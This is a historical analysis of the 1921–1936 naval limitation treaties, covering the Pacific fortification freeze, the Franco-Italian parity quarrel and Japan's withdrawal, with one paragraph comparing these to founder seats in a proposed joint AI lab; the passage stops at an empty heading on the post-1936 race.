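A fleet that has crossed an ocean needs somewhere nearby to refuel and repair. In early December, Katō suggested that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands. Part of the record survives in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which describes a 1936 meeting where an American official read out the unpublished minutes.

On 2 December 1921, Katō told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour that he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent. He did not want to argue the technical case, but asked how he could justify 60 percent to his own people. News of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, he said, so it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii. Japan would do the same for Formosa (now Taiwan) and other islands.

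Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He had suggested letting either country build fortifications after giving notice, with the other then free to end the whole naval agreement. He eventually agreed to consider Katō's proposed freeze on fortifications if it bound all the Pacific powers and if Japan accepted the American ratio and a four-power pact to replace its alliance with Britain.

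The resulting Article XIX barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and from improving the repair yards already there. Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong and most of its Pacific islands east of 110 degrees longitude, which exempted Singapore. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins and the islands south of Kyushu. Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed these restrictions, but the minutes show that Katō asked for them.

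The freeze greatly benefited Japan. The Philippines lay about 1,700 miles from Japan and more than 4,500 from Pearl Harbor, with no fortified American base between. A December 1921 newspaper article in Papers Past warned readers to discount the 5:3 ratio for that reason. In April 1922, an American critic called the outcome an unprecedented naval victory for Japan and said the quarrel over percentages hid its real aim (Teaching American History, *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, 1922). The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), concludes that the treaty gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters" while keeping both countries' home territories safe.

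The freeze on fortifications probably hurt the United States less than it helped Japan. At the 1936 meeting, the American chief of naval operations remarked that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called them indefensible. Retired naval officers had complained in the 1920s that the freeze crippled the fleet. They may have been right about its effect on war plans, but Congress would have had to pay for the bases they had in mind.

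### Saving the *Mutsu*

Hughes had listed the *Mutsu*, Japan's newest battleship, for scrapping as an unfinished ship. Katō replied that it had already sailed 500 miles under its own power and had entered service at the end of November. Schoolchildren had helped pay for it. Scrapping it would have been humiliating as well as wasteful, and Katō said it would be very hard for him to defend at home.

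Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older battleship, the *Settsu*. To keep the ratio, the Americans finished two ships of similar power and the British gained the right to build two new ones, with both navies scrapping older ships in exchange. These changes raised the final ceilings 5 percent above Hughes's figures, adding 65,000 tons to the three navies' combined limit. The concession was relatively easy to make because each party's share stayed the same.

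### Fear of an open race

These concessions made 60 percent easier to accept, but Japan's leaders also thought refusing would leave them worse off. Katō had drawn up the plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers himself, and he knew the government could not pay for it. Costlow quotes him as saying, when he heard of the American invitation, that he wanted to scrap the plan "when given a chance".

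During the talks, Katō consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo. They answered that a 70 percent ratio and a successful conference were both absolutely necessary. They would accept less than 70 percent, since Japan could not match American numbers if the talks collapsed. Katō later told colleagues that the 10:10:6 ratio benefited Japan because it limited two much stronger countries.

Economic figures support him. Naval Gazing puts Japan's economy at 18 percent the size of America's. To maintain a fleet 60 percent the size of America's, Japan would have to spend about 3.3 times as large a share of its national income as America did. In an arms race, Japan would have had to keep up that effort against an opponent that could always build more.

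But the United States might not have raced. Many in Congress wanted to cut naval spending, and Costlow himself argues that the treaty mostly confirmed reductions all three governments had already chosen. If so, the American threat was partly a bluff. Harding seems to have understood this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he asked for a plan drastic enough to prove his good intentions and to guarantee the support of Congress if others rejected it. A generous offer made the threat more believable, because a refusal could have given him the votes to build.

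Japan's civilian leaders also had diplomatic reasons for accepting a lower ratio. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reports that Foreign Minister Uchida would yield on the ratio as part of a general Pacific settlement. Uchida told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that Britain, the United States and France would necessarily stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. He also said that the government had taken the decision on the ratio away from the naval experts and given it to the delegation. This transfer made agreement possible in 1921, but it left a faction of officers who never accepted the result and later helped take Japan out of the treaty.

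### Reading Japan's cables

The Americans knew much of this at the time. Their codebreaking office, known as the black chamber, was reading Japanese government cables during the conference. The U.S. Naval Institute says the decoded messages confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what it would take to get agreement on 10:10:6.

The press reports were accurate. A dispatch from Tokyo dated 3 December, held by the National Library of New Zealand, reported that the government had told Katō to accept the American ratio and to seek limits on fortifications in Hawaii and the Philippines. But a newspaper story may be a guess or a deliberate leak. Japan's coded instructions to its delegation were much better evidence, and reading them let Hughes hold out for 60 percent with little fear that Japan would walk out.

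It is hard to say how much the cables changed the result. Hughes had called 60 percent essential within about a week of his opening speech, and The National Interest notes that American naval planners insisted on it as a maximum. Without the codebreakers, he might still have held firm, or he might have compromised at 65 percent, which would have tempted a negotiator who couldn't see the other side's instructions.

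### Did the ratio record the balance of power?

American officials said the treaty ratio reflected the existing strength of the fleets, and they had some evidence. A dispatch of 29 November in Papers Past's *Limited Navies* reports that Japan's strength ranged from 45 to 60 percent of America's, depending on the counting method, and that Washington had chosen the figure most favorable to Japan. Another dispatch, from the National Library of New Zealand, reports that a half-complete ship counted as half its eventual tonnage.

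Combining Hughes's scrapping lists with the treaty's list of ships kept gives a rough check. The table treats the *Mutsu* as finished and leaves out the *Settsu*, so Japan's true share was slightly higher in the first three rows.

| What counts | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships only | 728,000 | 461,000 | 63% |
| Finished ships, plus unfinished ones in proportion* | 1,037,000 | 525,000 | 51% |
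| All ships, as if every unfinished one were complete | 1,346,000 | 716,000 | 53% |
| Treaty ceilings | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |

*This row assumes, for illustration, that the American ships were half built on average and the Japanese ones a quarter built.

So Hughes's claim to have been generous holds only if part-built ships count. Neither method is obviously right. The first row, which counts only finished ships, is a poor guide to fighting strength because about a third of each finished fleet consisted of old ships with little value in a modern battle. But the other rows include American ships that Congress might have refused to finish. Japan's demand for 70 percent was higher than all of these figures, so it was based on what Japan thought it needed rather than what it had.

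Parity between Britain and the United States reflected their existing fleets even less. Britain's finished capital ships totaled up to 990,000 tons, over a third more than America's, although it had already scrapped some of them. The United States would have moved ahead only by completing its building program. Britain accepted parity because it expected to lose its lead. According to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994), four years of war had left Britain's economy too weak for any government to put much more money into naval supremacy.

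The order of the navies in the ratio was correct, since no method of counting puts Japan's navy level with the American and British navies. Japan's exact share depended on which ships the negotiators chose to count, what each government feared would happen without a treaty, and how much the US government knew about the Japanese delegation's instructions.

The carrier ceilings are the clearest evidence that the ratio did more than record existing strength. Aircraft carriers were so new in 1922 that the treaty classed every one afloat or under construction as experimental and let its owner replace it at any time. Britain had the most experience with them, and the US Navy was still converting its first from a coal ship. The negotiators had almost no existing balance of power in carriers to preserve, yet they set Japan's ceiling at exactly 60 percent of America's.

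## Why did France and Italy quarrel over equal places in the lower tier?

In 1922, France and Italy received the same 175,000-ton ceiling on capital ships, which left Italy very pleased and France appalled. The two governments argued about it for more than a decade, making it harder for the three larger navies to keep their own limits.

### France's claim at Washington

For most of the nineteenth century France had the world's second-largest navy. By 1921 its warships were obsolete because the war on the Western Front had diverted resources to the army (White, *The French Navy and the Washington Conference*, 1969). French delegates still came to Washington expecting parity with Japan (Engvig, *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*).

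France and Italy had to wait to learn their shares because Hughes wanted to settle the American, British and Japanese shares first, since only those three could afford to keep racing. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that the French asked to join the talks. They feared that the others would fix a principle that would later count against France. Hughes replied that nothing under discussion hurt French interests. But the principle was to base shares on existing strength, which put France at a disadvantage because it had built few ships since 1914.

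The Spectator (1921) reported that France claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each the day after the three powers settled on 5:5:3. The total, 350,000 tons, would have been somewhat more than Japan's ceiling. According to *France's Big Naval Proposal*, a newspaper dispatch from the conference, Italy opposed the claim but would have had to match it.

Hughes wrote to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, that the three larger navies were cutting their strength by 40 percent and that an equal cut would leave France with 102,000 tons. He was offering 175,000. He added that Italy would cause no difficulty once France agreed, so the success of the conference depended on Briand. The Evening Post printed the letter in *A Frank Statement* (1921).

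Briand gave way on capital ships, which he called attacking ships. He refused similar reductions in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines, saying that France needed these vessels to defend its coasts and its routes to the colonies. He gave up little, because France had hardly any money for battleships in the 1920s, and Engvig argues that he got what the French navy most wanted. Britain's demand for cruisers also hindered a broader treaty, and the smaller warships had no tonnage ceilings until 1930.

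Hughes's rule of existing strength doesn't explain why Italy got the same ceiling as France. According to the treaty's list of ships in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Italy kept 83 percent as much capital-ship tonnage as France. Under Hughes's rule, a French ceiling of 175,000 tons would have meant about 145,000 for Italy, but the treaty allowed Italy 175,000 as well.

### Equal fleets in unequal seas

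France had coasts on the Atlantic, the Channel and the Mediterranean, and an overseas empire second only to Britain's, while Italy could keep its whole fleet in the Mediterranean. If both navies had 175,000 tons of battleships and France stationed a third of its tonnage elsewhere, it would have about 117,000 tons in the Mediterranean, and Italy would lead there by 1.5 to 1. France would need 262,500 tons in total to draw level, so no single ratio could make Italy equal overall and France equal in the Mediterranean. That sea mattered a great deal to France because its war plans relied on shipping troops from North Africa.

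Italian naval planners argued in a 1928 memorandum that France's two coasts were a great advantage, because they made a blockade impossible (quoted in Palayret 1998, *L'Alliance impossible*, a history of Franco-Italian relations in the 1930s). Britain had guaranteed the border between France and Germany in the Locarno treaty of 1925, so the Italians reasoned that the British fleet would protect northern France. The French could then concentrate their ships in the Mediterranean, next to Italy's supply routes. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what Britain would do in a war, and they could not settle that by counting ships.

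Italy also wanted parity as a matter of rank. Benito Mussolini, who took power in 1922, believed that navies determined the hierarchy of states in peacetime. His government said it would accept any ceiling, however low, as long as no other continental European power had a higher one. Italy's admirals knew that France could outbuild them, so they wanted a treaty to bring the French fleet down to a size Italy could afford. They would have given up formal equality in return for real French cuts. But Mussolini cared more about the principle, and in November 1929 his cabinet demanded parity even at a higher level than the existing one.

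France's public case was also weaker than it looked. In 1924 the navy planned a fleet of 800,000 metric tons, counting every kind of warship. Officials defended the figure in terms of "absolute needs" such as coastlines and colonies. One French paper combined territory, length of coast and distance of communications into an index, which gave Britain 10, France 3, Japan 1.6 and Italy 1. Palayret shows that the naval staff had privately based the figure on a war against Germany and Italy together, then added a margin of 240,000 tons. The French foreign ministry noticed the weakness and asked how anyone could work out the force needed to protect the route to North Africa without considering the fleets that might attack it.

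### Geneva and London

In February 1927 President Coolidge invited the other four powers to negotiate limits on the smaller warships. *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* (1927) relays the note in which France declined. The French argued that all navies had an interest in light vessels, so five powers should not settle the question outside the League of Nations. They also wanted one limit on each navy's total tonnage, which it could divide among types of ship, and they would not discuss navies separately from armies and air forces. They appealed to the equality of states, great or small, although their government would not accept equality with Italy.

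Italy stayed away as well, and the American record is titled *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The conference failed mainly for other reasons. The U.S. Naval Institute puts much of the blame on a clash between Britain and the United States over cruisers. Even if those two had agreed, Britain would have accepted a ceiling without knowing what France and Italy would build.

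All five powers met in London in January 1930. Briand, by then foreign minister, suggested that France could consider parity with Italy in the Mediterranean alone if the powers there signed a security pact. This made sense because a reliable British promise of help would be worth as much to France as the extra ships. But Britain would not make a firm military commitment, so France went back to asking for tonnage.

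Italy insisted on parity in principle but was more flexible about actual ships. The Spectator's *France and Italy* reports that Italy eventually offered France a lead of 150,000 tons in obsolescent ships, while France held out for at least 200,000 tons in modern ones. The age of the ships mattered as much as the tonnage. The French admiral François Darlan put France's existing lead at 280,000 tons, but at only 110,000 without ships built before 1922. He thought Italy could catch up in five years if it found the money.

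The deadlock split the resulting treaty in two. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 for all five powers, though France and Italy could each still build the 70,000 tons they had been free to start in 1927 and 1929. Part III limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines only for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy would join Part III if they later agreed on terms.

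The three larger powers could not be sure what France and Italy would build, so they added an escalator clause. It let any of the three exceed its Part III limits if building by a country outside Part III threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion. An Italian cruiser program could therefore lead France to build more, then Britain, and then the United States and Japan, though the last two had no quarrel with Italy. The Spectator compared the danger to a stone thrown into a pool. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers, but by then it was also worried about German rearmament.

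### The bargain of 1931

Britain had the most to gain from bringing the two countries in. On 1 March 1931 its foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, brokered a compromise with them known as the Bases of Agreement. It left parity open and dealt only with what each navy could build by the end of 1936. The two amounts were almost the same, with France allowed at most 6,800 tons more than Italy.

The bargaining beforehand shows how much the exact figures mattered. According to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1931), France was ready in January to stop at seven heavy cruisers and Italy at six, provided Italy kept its theoretical right to parity in light cruisers. France wanted 75,000 tons of submarines and offered Italy 45,000. Italy held out for 52,700, the limit the London treaty had set for Britain, the United States and Japan.

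Within weeks, disagreement over replacing obsolete ships threatened the compromise. *Naval Pact in Danger*, a press report from that April, explains that Henderson had kept this question in the background, hoping to settle it during the drafting. The question turned out to involve about 70,000 tons, more than ten times the French lead that Italy had been willing to accept.

In August, France proposed a new formula under which each country would cut its average annual building since the Washington treaty by a quarter. The American diplomat Kirk forwarded Italy's reply in *The Chargé in Italy (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1931). The Italians calculated that the formula would raise France's lead over six years from 6,800 tons to 45,680. They objected especially to counting 1922 to 1924, when Italy was in political and economic trouble and laid down only 8,563 tons, against France's 75,225.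 Without those three years, the formula would have given France a lead of only about 18,500 tons. Hughes had tried to avoid arguments about national needs by counting ships, but the parties could still argue about which ships to count.

By March 1932 France and Italy were making their fourth attempt at an agreement since the London conference. *Naval Armaments*, another press report, describes a French offer of parity in the Mediterranean only. France would keep extra squadrons for its distant colonies, and others in the Atlantic and North Sea at least equal to Germany's permitted fleet. The offer suited France's geography, but Italy would have had to trust France not to move its Atlantic ships, which could reach the Mediterranean from Brest within days.

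### New battleships

Without an agreement, each navy built against the other. France built unusually large destroyers to deal with Italian light cruisers, and Italy designed new light cruisers to deal with the destroyers. Engvig traces how the competition spread to battleships. In 1929 Germany's *Deutschland* class, heavily armed cruisers with 11-inch guns, became known. France was already planning a fast ship to hunt Italian cruisers, and it enlarged the design into the 26,500-ton *Dunkerque* class, with 13-inch guns. Italy responded with the much bigger *Littorio* class, and France then designed the 37,250-ton *Richelieu*, with 15-inch guns.

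Most of this building was legal. Two *Littorios*, officially of 35,000 tons each, exactly filled Italy's allowance. But Britain, the United States and Japan had promised not to start any battleships before 1937, so for several years France and Italy, which had the lowest ceilings of the five navies, were the only ones laying down battleships.

### Germany's 35 percent

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 changed France's position again. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a few old battleships and no submarines, but Britain now accepted a German fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage, with a higher share for submarines. Britain negotiated the figure with Germany alone, two months after joining France and Italy at Stresa to condemn German rearmament.

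The British had a reasonable case, since Germany was going to build anyway and a ceiling of 35 percent would leave Britain with nearly three times Germany's tonnage. But the agreement alarmed France, which had no part in making it. France's own ceiling in battleships was 33 percent of Britain's. Applied to Britain's 525,000 tons, the new ratio allowed Germany 183,750 tons, or 8,750 more than France.

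France laid down the *Richelieu* that October. Even at the ship's official 35,000 tons, this brought French battleship construction to 88,000 tons, including the two *Dunkerques*. The London text would have allowed 70,000 before 1937. Britain could not easily object, because it had just excused Germany from the limits of an older treaty.

### Looking sideways

Neither France nor Italy put much effort into closing the gap with Britain. Italy's naval plans in the 1920s ruled out a war with Britain, so the size of the French fleet mattered more to Italy's safety than the size of the British one. France also mattered more to Italy's rank, because Italy could hope to equal France but not Britain, and any shortfall in tonnage would be obvious. France did ask for as much tonnage as Japan, a higher-ranked navy, but it dropped that claim within days. States in a lower tier seem to watch whichever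 rival is close enough to threaten or overtake them.

Concessions in the upper tier can also encourage demands in the lower tier. In 1929 French diplomats observed that Britain's grant of parity to the United States had encouraged Italy to demand parity with France. Different tonnage limits at the Washington Conference would probably not have prevented the quarrel, since any French lead large enough to satisfy France would have offended Italy. Compensating France in another way might have done more. Japan had received a freeze on Pacific fortifications along with its lower ratio, but France received no security guarantee in the Mediterranean.

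A joint AI lab could face the same dispute over who counts as a founder. MacAskill's plan makes Germany a founding member because of its role in the chip industry, but leaves out France, the home of Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers. A French government might find Germany's seat harder to accept than America's 52 percent. Adding France would take little equity from the other founders, since the average share of the eight founders other than the United States would fall from about 1.9 to 1.7 percent. But Italy or India could then ask why France had a better claim than they did.

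## Why did Japan leave the naval treaties?

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of the conference on a replacement. The terms had not become harsher since Japan accepted 60 percent of American battleship strength in 1922, and in 1930 it had won better ratios for most smaller ships. The main change was inside Japan, where officers who had opposed the 60 percent ratio from the start took control of the navy.

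### Two factions in one navy

At the conference, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji firmly opposed the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō (no relation), who accepted the ratio. Katō Kanji thought 70 percent was the least Japan could safely accept. According to an account that Costlow quotes, witnesses heard him shout in tears on the day Japan gave way that war with America had begun.

*Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) traces the split between the minister and Katō Kanji. The minister called his opponent's view "quite proper" for naval defense alone, but thought that sound finances and good relations with Britain and the United States did more for Japan's security. His supporters became known as the treaty faction and Katō Kanji's as the fleet faction. The treaty faction ran the Navy Ministry. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) notes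 that opposition was strongest on the Naval General Staff, the navy's command and planning body.

Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in 1922 and died in office a year later, but his policy lasted several more years. In September 1928 a navy research committee still reported that the Washington system had benefited Japan. The savings were also large. Armaments fell from 47.8 percent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930.

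### The London terms of 1930

The Washington treaty set no tonnage ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the London conference of 1930 aimed to add them. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, wanted to cut spending and stay on good terms with the Western powers. But his cabinet decided to ask for 70 percent of American tonnage in these smaller ships overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and the 78,000 tons of submarines that Japan already had (National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*).

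The Americans objected, mainly over heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential in battle. Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise in private. The ceilings in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* follow it:

| Class | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
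| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan's total was 1,290 tons short of 70 percent of the American total, a gap smaller than one large destroyer. It came that close only because it had equality in submarines, and without them its share was 66.4 percent. Equality required Japan to give up about a third of its existing submarine force.

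Japan's 60 percent ratio in heavy cruisers would not take full effect before the treaty expired at the end of 1936, because the United States agreed not to complete its sixteenth ship before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938. Japan would have about 72 percent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935 and still about 68 percent when the treaty expired. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, still objected. He had some reason to, since the last American ships would arrive soon after the next negotiation, and Japan would have to bargain up from 60 percent again.

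### Who could set the size of the navy?

Hamaguchi argued that refusing the compromise would start an arms race Japan couldn't win. In London, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, hinted that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi then went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty. Katō Kanji gave way, and Japan signed on 22 April 1930. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the decision caused a fistfight within the Japanese delegation. But when the negotiators came home in June, a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered them as heroes.

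The constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, and the opponents claimed that the cabinet had usurped his authority by signing over the objections of his naval chief of staff. The cabinet also had a good claim to decide the matter, since it conducted diplomacy and had to find the money for ships, and the emperor himself had asked for the treaty. But the accusation shifted the dispute from tonnage, where the gap was tiny, to loyalty. The main opposition party, the Seiyūkai, took it up, as did Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, Japan's most famous sailor. Tōgō had approved the Washington terms in 1921, but the National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* places him among the treaty's opponents in 1930.

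Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. According to *Katō’s final years*, a chapter on Admiral Katō Kanji's later career, the cabinet had promised the navy extra money to make up for the treaty's "defects", and even Katō's successor as chief of staff was determined to get it. Six weeks after ratification, Sagoya Tomeo, a young right-winger enraged by the alleged usurpation, shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who resigned the following April and died of his wounds in August 1931 (National Diet Library's *Shooting of Prime Minister HAMAGUCHI Osachi*).

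### How the treaty faction lost the navy

The Depression hit Japan hard in 1930 and 1931, and the army began its conquest of Manchuria, in northeastern China, in September 1931. On 15 May 1932 young naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, even though he had led the Seiyūkai party when it attacked the London treaty. The courts gave the killers light sentences, and much of the public regarded them as heroes.

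Oh describes how the fleet faction used the murder. The vice chief of the Naval General Staff, a confidant of Katō Kanji, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers, and he got powers transferred from the navy ministry to the staff. The new navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced out moderate senior officers in 1933 and 1934. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaign, recounts that from mid-1933 the ministry's press office also published many booklets and pamphlets putting the navy's case to the public.

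By the summer of 1934 few people in the Japanese navy could safely defend the ratio. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) cites a petition from all officers ranked captain and above, asking the government to end the Washington treaty. The officers warned that their juniors might otherwise do something more hasty. A Japanese captain, Shimomura, told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that no delegate who accepted the existing ratio could return to Japan and live.

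### The common upper limit

The Japanese government settled its policy by early September. It asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the Washington treaty, so that Japan would not appear to be breaking up the system, and gave notice alone when they declined (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, 1934). The notice, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, ended the treaty after 31 December 1936, the same day the London limits expired.

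Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a common upper limit for every navy, low enough that Japan would also have to scrap ships. The American delegate Norman Davis later described the plan, in remarks that ibiblio reprints, as changing the 5-5-3 ratio to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. If the powers had set the common limit at Japan's battleship limit of 315,000 tons, Britain and the United States would each have lost 210,000 tons of their allowance.

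Davis, the chairman of the American delegation, answered the Japanese at the second London conference on 15 January 1936, the day they left. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security," he said (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that some countries had longer sea routes and more distant possessions to defend, so equal numbers would give superiority to a country in a naturally strong position.

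Under Japan's own rule, an attacker needed 1.5 times the defender's tonnage. If Japan and the United States each had 525,000 tons of battleships in the Pacific, neither could attack the other. But if the United States kept a third of its fleet in the Atlantic, it would have 350,000 tons in the Pacific, so equal total tonnage would give Japan exactly the 1.5 to 1 advantage it needed to attack. The Japanese could answer that they might have to fight Britain and the United States together, and would then be outnumbered two to one even if they had parity with each.

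### What the navies built under the caps

The battleship limits held until they expired, but the navies put much of their effort into other ships. Costlow quotes Asada's finding that Japan led the world in heavy-cruiser design and meant these ships as substitutes for battleships. Designers built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton maximum, and there was no limit on a country's total cruiser tonnage. Japan was held to 60 percent of American battleship tonnage, but by 1927 it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers finished or under construction, 38 percent more than the United States' 155,000, according to Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy.

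The London treaty closed most of this gap. It also counted aircraft carriers of any size against the carrier limits. It still exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and slow ships of up to 2,000 tons with few guns and no torpedoes.

Some ships were heavier than their owners declared. Japan listed the cruisers of its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes at 10,000 tons, but Hall puts their real weight some 3,000 tons higher. If all eight ships were that much overweight, Japan's real heavy-cruiser tonnage was about 132,000 rather than 108,400, or 74 percent of the American ceiling, which is more than the 70 percent the navy had failed to win in London. The added weight gave Japan no extra ships, and Hoffman finds no sign that it decided any battle. The Americans bent the rules as well. Their carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Britain protested against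 the way they modernized their battleships.

Nobody inspected the ships. Under the London treaty, each government had to report a ship's class, displacement, dimensions, draft and largest gun within a month of laying it down or completing it. A foreign naval architect could check whether those figures were consistent with each other, but they all came from the navy that had built the ship.

The most important departure from the ratios was legal and came from the United States building far less than it was entitled to. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorized only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, and President Hoover requested no new ships. Japan built close to its limits in every class. In 1936 it had 79,000 tons of carriers, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its ceiling of 135,000. Japan therefore had at least 93 percent of the American carrier tonnage,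 although the treaty ratio was 60 percent. According to Hall, Japan also had more cruisers than the United States for the life of the London treaty.

### Humiliation, politics or arithmetic?

Japanese diplomats often explained the decision to leave as a response to humiliation. In November 1934 Matsudaira said that Japan's hostility to the ratio came from the American Immigration Act of 1924, which had shut out Japanese immigrants and which the Japanese saw as an attempt to brand them as inferior. President Roosevelt called this explanation a smoke screen.

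The timing supports Roosevelt's explanation. As Oh points out, the clearest insults to Japan came in 1919, when the Western powers kept a racial equality clause out of the League of Nations covenant, and in 1924. Yet Japan kept to the Washington ratio throughout the 1920s and signed another naval treaty in 1930. Oh argues that its leaders thought recognition as a great power was worth having a smaller fleet. The slump discredited those leaders and their economic policy, and the fleet faction had an alternative ready.

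Humiliation helps explain what Japan asked for. By the navy's own rule, 70 percent of the American fleet was enough for defense, so a demand for 100 percent looks like a claim to equal status. Captain Shimomura suggested that Japan might be content with its existing total tonnage if the other powers recognized its right to build what it needed. British ministers considered a similar bargain, in which they would concede equality in principle and Japan would "voluntarily" declare limits that the governments had already negotiated. Matsudaira ruled out such an arrangement in October 1934, saying that the Japanese people would see any promise to stay below the common maximum as the ratio system in disguise. By then a formula that satisfied diplomats was not enough, because the navy had spent a year telling the public that the ratio was intolerable.

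Domestic politics explains the timing much better. The fleet faction had wanted the same thing since 1921 and got it only after the Depression, the assassinations and the purge had removed its opponents. The financial case for limits had also weakened. In the 1920s governments believed cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s deficit spending, even on warships, seemed to be reviving Japan's economy.

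Japan's expansion in China also contributed to its decision to leave the treaties. Japan left the League of Nations after other members condemned its conquest of Manchuria. In 1934 Matsudaira proposed that the United States recognize Japan's position in the western Pacific and that Japan recognize the American position in the eastern Pacific. A government with that ambition had a use for a fleet the Americans couldn't challenge. Japan's conduct also made the Americans less willing to compromise, and Davis cited the situation in the Far East when he rejected parity.

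These two explanations are hard to separate because the ratio helped cause the political change. Hall calls the ratio "a disastrous mistake", partly because it isolated the pro-Western leaders who had to defend it at home. The Depression would have damaged those leaders anyway, but without the unequal numbers the fleet faction would have had a much weaker case to put to the public.

The military explanation starts with the gap between the fleet the treaties allowed the United States and the fleet it actually had. While the Americans neglected their navy, Japan's actual ratio was much better than 60 percent. Roosevelt began to build in 1933, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years. All of this was within the treaty limits, so Japan's relative position was going to get worse even if the terms stayed the same. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman said that American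 building up to the treaty limits "causes uneasiness in Japan" (Papers Past's *Naval Policy*). New American carriers and submarines could also sail twice as far as their predecessors, which reduced the value of the freeze on Pacific fortifications.

If the upper tier leaves its allowance unused, the lower tier can easily get used to a smaller gap than the treaty allows. It then sees a threat when the upper tier builds what the treaty already allowed.

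But while this gave Japan a reason to want better terms, it was a poor reason to leave. Leaving freed Britain and the United States, both stronger than Japan, from their ceilings and ended the freeze on fortifications that Japan had won in 1922. The fleet faction could gain from an open race only if the Americans were slow to join it. Costlow quotes the historian John Maurer's view that hesitant rearmament in Britain and the United States tempted Japanese naval leaders to expect such a delay. The military explanation therefore depends on a misjudgment that the navy's new leaders had strong political reasons not to examine closely.

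### Whom did the treaties restrain?

Historians disagree about whom the treaties restrained most. Hall concludes that after the scrapping of ships in 1922 the treaties had very little effect on Japan's operational strength, and that from 1931 they restrained Britain and the United States more. Hoffman argues that they mainly restrained Japan, since Congress was already cutting the American navy before the Washington conference and kept it small to save money and out of pacifism. Stimson took a similar view of the London treaty, which he had negotiated. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, he blamed Congress and the president, who had public support, for the ships that America didn't build.

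A ceiling directly restrains only a navy that would otherwise exceed it. Without the treaties, all three powers would probably have exceeded their battleship limits, at least at first. In the smaller classes, Japan was at or near its limits while the United States was well below most of its own, so Hoffman's argument is stronger there. Some of Hall's evidence also supports Hoffman. Japan's 1931 and 1934 programs included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits expired, and the navy is unlikely to have chosen that timing if the limits had meant nothing.

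The treaties may still have indirectly limited British and American shipbuilding. Before each conference, the British Treasury could argue that it was foolish to build ships that the next agreement might require Britain to scrap, and Britain cut its cruiser program in 1927 and 1929 partly as a diplomatic gesture. Costlow finds the same reasoning in Congress. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because both governments wanted to save money anyway.

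According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians broadly agree that the treaty system reduced spending and improved relations while it lasted but did not stop navies competing. On this reading, the treaties postponed a race. Among the wartime generation, the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought the United States would have been better prepared without any of the treaties, while many Japanese came to believe that their country had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war by keeping them.

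### The race after 1936

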